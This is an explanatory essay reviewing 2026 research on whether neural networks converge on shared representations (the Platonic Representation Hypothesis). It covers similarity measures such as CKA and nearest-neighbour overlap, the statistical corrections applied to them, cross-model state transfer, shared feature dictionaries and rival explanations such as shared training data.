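Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in two models. Suppose the five words closest to "robin" are "sparrow", "wren", "thrush", "finch" and "crow" in one model, and "sparrow", "thrush", "finch", "eagle" and "Batman" in the other. Three of the five match, so the score for "robin" is 0.6. The score for the two models is the average over all items. It depends only on which items are in each list, not on their distances.

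Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items, near or far. For each model, researchers subtract the average vector and make a table of the dot products between all pairs of items. If K and L are the two tables, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

The cosine between the tables equals 1 when they are proportional. A few broad contrasts, such as code versus prose, can account for most of its value.

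Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched on average. This is still far above the 1% or so expected from unrelated models, for which any of the other 1,023 items would be equally likely to be among the ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

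### How size inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike simply because they are larger. One reason is their width. If two models' vectors are independent random noise with d dimensions, their expected CKA over n items is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 1,024 items and 4,096 dimensions. Real representations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their baseline is usually lower, but it still tends to rise with width. The chance level of neighbour overlap, by contrast, depends only on k and n.

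Depth also inflates scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 32 and 24 layers, that is the best of 768 scores, and taking the best of more scores gives a higher result by chance. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so these two effects can produce the trend that the hypothesis predicts.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that pictures no longer go with their own, and then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a threshold t that unrelated pairings exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

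(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if the original score s is below t. A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For CKA, the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Other measures of global structure gave results similar to CKA's, and a version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after correction. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

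A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but not zero. The correction weakens the original study less than later ones that relied on CKA, because Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA and based their case on comparing neighbours. Shuffling tests only whether two sets of representations are related at all, so a model of pictures and a model of captions can pass easily while organising most things differently.

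### Ten neighbours among 15 million

A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain only a handful of cars, so a photograph of a car is likely to have the same nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures and captions. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbours in the vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model might be captions that name the same make. The overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. At the larger sizes, many of the remaining matches for the single nearest neighbour were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

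Finding the same ten items among millions is harder for any two models, but two language models, or two vision models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between pictures and text also held steady when the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of the collection as it grew. Ten out of 1,024 is about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement Gröger's team found was agreement about broad categories. That seems right, and it leaves little support for the Aristotelian hypothesis at fine scales, at least between pictures and text.

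Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued. They compared 55 language models, including recent ones, with the DINOv2 family of vision models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer language models that scored higher no longer agreed more closely with DINOv2. On the older tests of common sense and next-word prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision models may have limited the agreement, since the study didn't pair stronger language models with stronger vision models.

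Missing detail in the captions explains part of the gap. Longer captions raised agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between pictures and text then reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by comparing the full ranking of distances. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text share a coarse layout and differ in the details. But when they ranked distances only among pictures of the same kind of object, agreement rose to 77–85% of the level for two vision models, so on at least one measure the models don't disagree most about fine distinctions.

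### Links and lengths

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap covers only nearby items, while CKA covers all of them and also takes account of how strongly they are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences. For each model, it joined all 1,024 items into a single tree with the smallest total length, which has 1,023 links, and then counted the links that two models had in common. This link overlap also tended to rise with model size after correction. Across the same 204 pairs of models, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. The paper concludes that models share the global pattern of relations as well as the local one.

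The tree reflects local as well as global structure, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. A high correlation with neighbour overlap is therefore unsurprising.

The researchers then required the lengths of the shared links to agree. If a link has length D in one model and D′ in the other, after adjusting for overall scale, it earns a credit of

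exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ),

where a smaller τ is stricter.

| τ | Credit for a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last row requires almost identical lengths, so its low scores mean little. The middle row is roughly what we would expect if lengths typically differed by about 10%. The advantage of larger models shrank as the test became stricter, which is more informative. Larger models are more alike in which items they place together, but not clearly more alike in how far apart they place them. These results all come from the same 1,024 pictures and captions, so the objection about coarse categories applies here too.

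### Untrained models agree more

Comparing two language models raises a different problem, because both process the same text. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions with random weights.

Usama and Chang did not correct these scores by shuffling, and with 800 items and thousands of dimensions, width could account for a good part of them. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and width can't explain that result because the chance level for neighbour overlap is below 1%.

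A random network preserves some of the similarity between its inputs, so two different random networks will each give similar vectors to two arithmetic problems with similar wording and layout. In the same way, two people who can't read Greek might sort a pile of letters written in Greek by length and handwriting, and agree almost perfectly. Once they had learned Greek, they would sort by content and probably agree less.

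A high score between two language models therefore can't show that both have learned something about the world if untrained models score higher. Usama and Chang go further and argue that training makes models less alike. Total scores do fall with training, but training may replace a strong agreement about wording with a weaker agreement about meaning, and the totals can't separate the two. When Leino and Tiedemann compared English sentences with Finnish translations, where most of the wording differs, trained models scored well above an untrained one. Comparisons of pictures with captions largely avoid the problem, since nothing in an untrained network would make it group photographs of dogs in the same way as sentences about dogs.

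Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models resembled one another much more while reading a problem than while producing an answer. A correctness probe trained on one model predicted whether other models would answer correctly with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. The models therefore shared little information about correctness and hardly relied on it.

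### Using another model's state

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model can use another's representations, which similarity scores don't show. They did this by moving internal states between models. Given "The capital of Germany is", a recipient model normally outputs "Berlin". They took a different model's state at the word "France", converted it, and used it to replace the recipient's state at "Germany". If the recipient then outputs "Paris", it has used the other model's representation to look up a fact in its own weights.

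The conversion is very restricted. If z_A is the donor's state, and μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average states, the recipient receives

z_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A),

where R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and s is a single number that stretches everything equally. When the models have the same width, such a map preserves all angles and all relative distances. It can turn the donor's arrangement as a whole, but it can't move France closer to Germany.

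Cheng and colleagues used 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion weights, and 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. They fitted the conversion on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models got right and tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41%. Using the recipient's own state for a subject such as "France" worked 55% of the time, so converted states worked about three quarters as often as the recipient's own. Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%.

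More flexible conversions rarely did better than the rotation. A small trained neural network beat it in one pair of models and did worse in 11. A flexible map fitted to a few thousand facts can easily overfit, so this doesn't prove that the true relationship is a rotation, but the rotation is clearly a good approximation. Converting a state from model A to B and then from B to C typically worked 99% as well as converting it directly from A to C. A version of the rotation that used only 256 directions per model retained 74% of the full rotation's accuracy.

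This is much stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the recipient model has to use what it receives. It also goes beyond the theorem Nielsen and colleagues restated, which concerns models that make the same predictions. Cheng and colleagues found a simpler relationship than an arbitrary linear map, and they found it between earlier states in models whose predictions differ.

How much the donor contributes is less clear. Its state at "France" may already contain some information about Paris, in which case part of the answer is transferred too. This matters most for another result, in which converted states let recipients produce 18% of the facts that they had stored but failed to recall. The experiment also tested only factual recall. One rotation worked for countries, books and other subjects, so the two models' arrangements match across a wide range of subjects, but each model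 may still represent those subjects separately.

### Features that recur across models

If models agree because they have learned the same separable features, a single feature dictionary should describe several of them. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained such a dictionary on four models of about a billion weights each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation as separate dictionaries did. The strengths of its entries were 1.8 times as correlated between models as those of entries the researchers matched after training separate dictionaries.

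Some of this agreement comes from the method. During training, the four models often had to choose their active entries jointly, and the objective rewarded entries that could reconstruct one model's state from another's. Comparing separately trained dictionaries is also a weak test, since even two dictionaries for the same model differ between training runs. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and decoder for each. One was Qwen3.5-2B, in which three out of four blocks use a different kind of attention. Its reconstruction was 97% as good as with its own dictionary. However, the researchers trained each new model's encoder and decoder to work with the entries that the original models had selected, so the same objection partly applies to this test. Attaching a network with random weights would show how much of the fit depends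 on the network having been trained.

The entries' effects matched less well than their meanings. The researchers scored how closely each entry was tied to the model's input and to its output, and these scores correlated between models at only 0.52 and 0.48, respectively. Two models can therefore have an entry for the same concept but use it differently.

Bangachev and colleagues link agreement between models to factoring more directly. They describe each object as a short list of attributes. They trained sparse autoencoders on different models and found that the models' representations often agreed more when items were compared by their active entries than by the original vectors. Their account also explains why neighbours can match when distances don't. Suppose two models both represent robins and sparrows as small, flying birds, but one gives "flying" twice as much weight. The distances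 will differ, yet in both models a robin will be closer to a sparrow than to a truck. This suggests that what models have in common is at least partly separable into features, but it doesn't show that each feature has the same role in many subjects.

Context also changes concepts in partly similar ways across models. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to, for example, the feelings the word evokes. They measured how each word's vector shifted between the neutral sentence and the others, then used one model to predict the shifts in another with better than chance accuracy. For example, to predict how "hospital" would shift in Llama, they found words that shifted like "hospital" in Qwen and averaged those words' shifts in Llama.

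Hu and colleagues stress that asking about feelings does not shift every word by the same amount in the same direction, which it would do if context and concept were perfectly factored. They also stress that no single direction dominates. But their figures imply that a typical shift is about 38 to 50 degrees from the average shift, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. The effect of context therefore has a substantial part that is common across words and a part that depends on the word, and the models share some of both.

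Hu and colleagues used a version of CKA designed to remove small-sample bias, and corrected the scores by shuffling. Models that scored higher on MMLU, the broad exam, still agreed more with the most capable model in the study (r = 0.779). The correlation with model size was 0.314 and not statistically significant. Global agreement that grows with ability may therefore be real among language models, even if it mostly disappears between language and vision models.

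### What else could make models agree

Shared architecture is a rival explanation for some of the similarity between models, because even the untrained transformers process text in similar ways. It can't explain the transfer of facts between models, because an untrained recipient would have no fact about Paris to look up. It also doesn't easily explain why networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text agree about broad categories.

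Shared training text is a more serious rival explanation for the similarity between models. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and the theorem about equal predictors applies to whatever distribution they learn, whether or not the text is true. Usama and Chang cite work by Zeyu Li and others that found that overlap in data and tasks is a cause of similarity between models. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. This could be because more examples bring models closer to the world, or because they bring models closer to the same habits of writing. The link that Hu and colleagues found between similarity and ability is ambiguous in the same way, since better models may simply have learned from better versions of the same text.

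Agreement between image and text models is harder to explain in this way, because photographs aren't copied from text. It is therefore the best evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, though also the coarsest. People still choose what to photograph, and many of those things are also things they write about. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that models share a structure but reject the inference to a Platonic reality, since the structure could come from the training algorithms, from human brains or from conditions on Earth.

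Researchers could separate some of these explanations by training models on text about an invented world. They would train one group on accurate accounts by different writers, with no two models sharing any documents. They would train another group on accounts that all contained the same false beliefs. If the models in the second group agreed with each other as closely as those in the first, researchers could not treat agreement alone as evidence of accuracy.

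The transfer experiment can't settle this, because Cheng and colleagues chose facts that both models got right. If both models had wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a converted state for "Australia" might lead the recipient model to "Sydney" just as reliably as the state for "France" leads it to "Paris".
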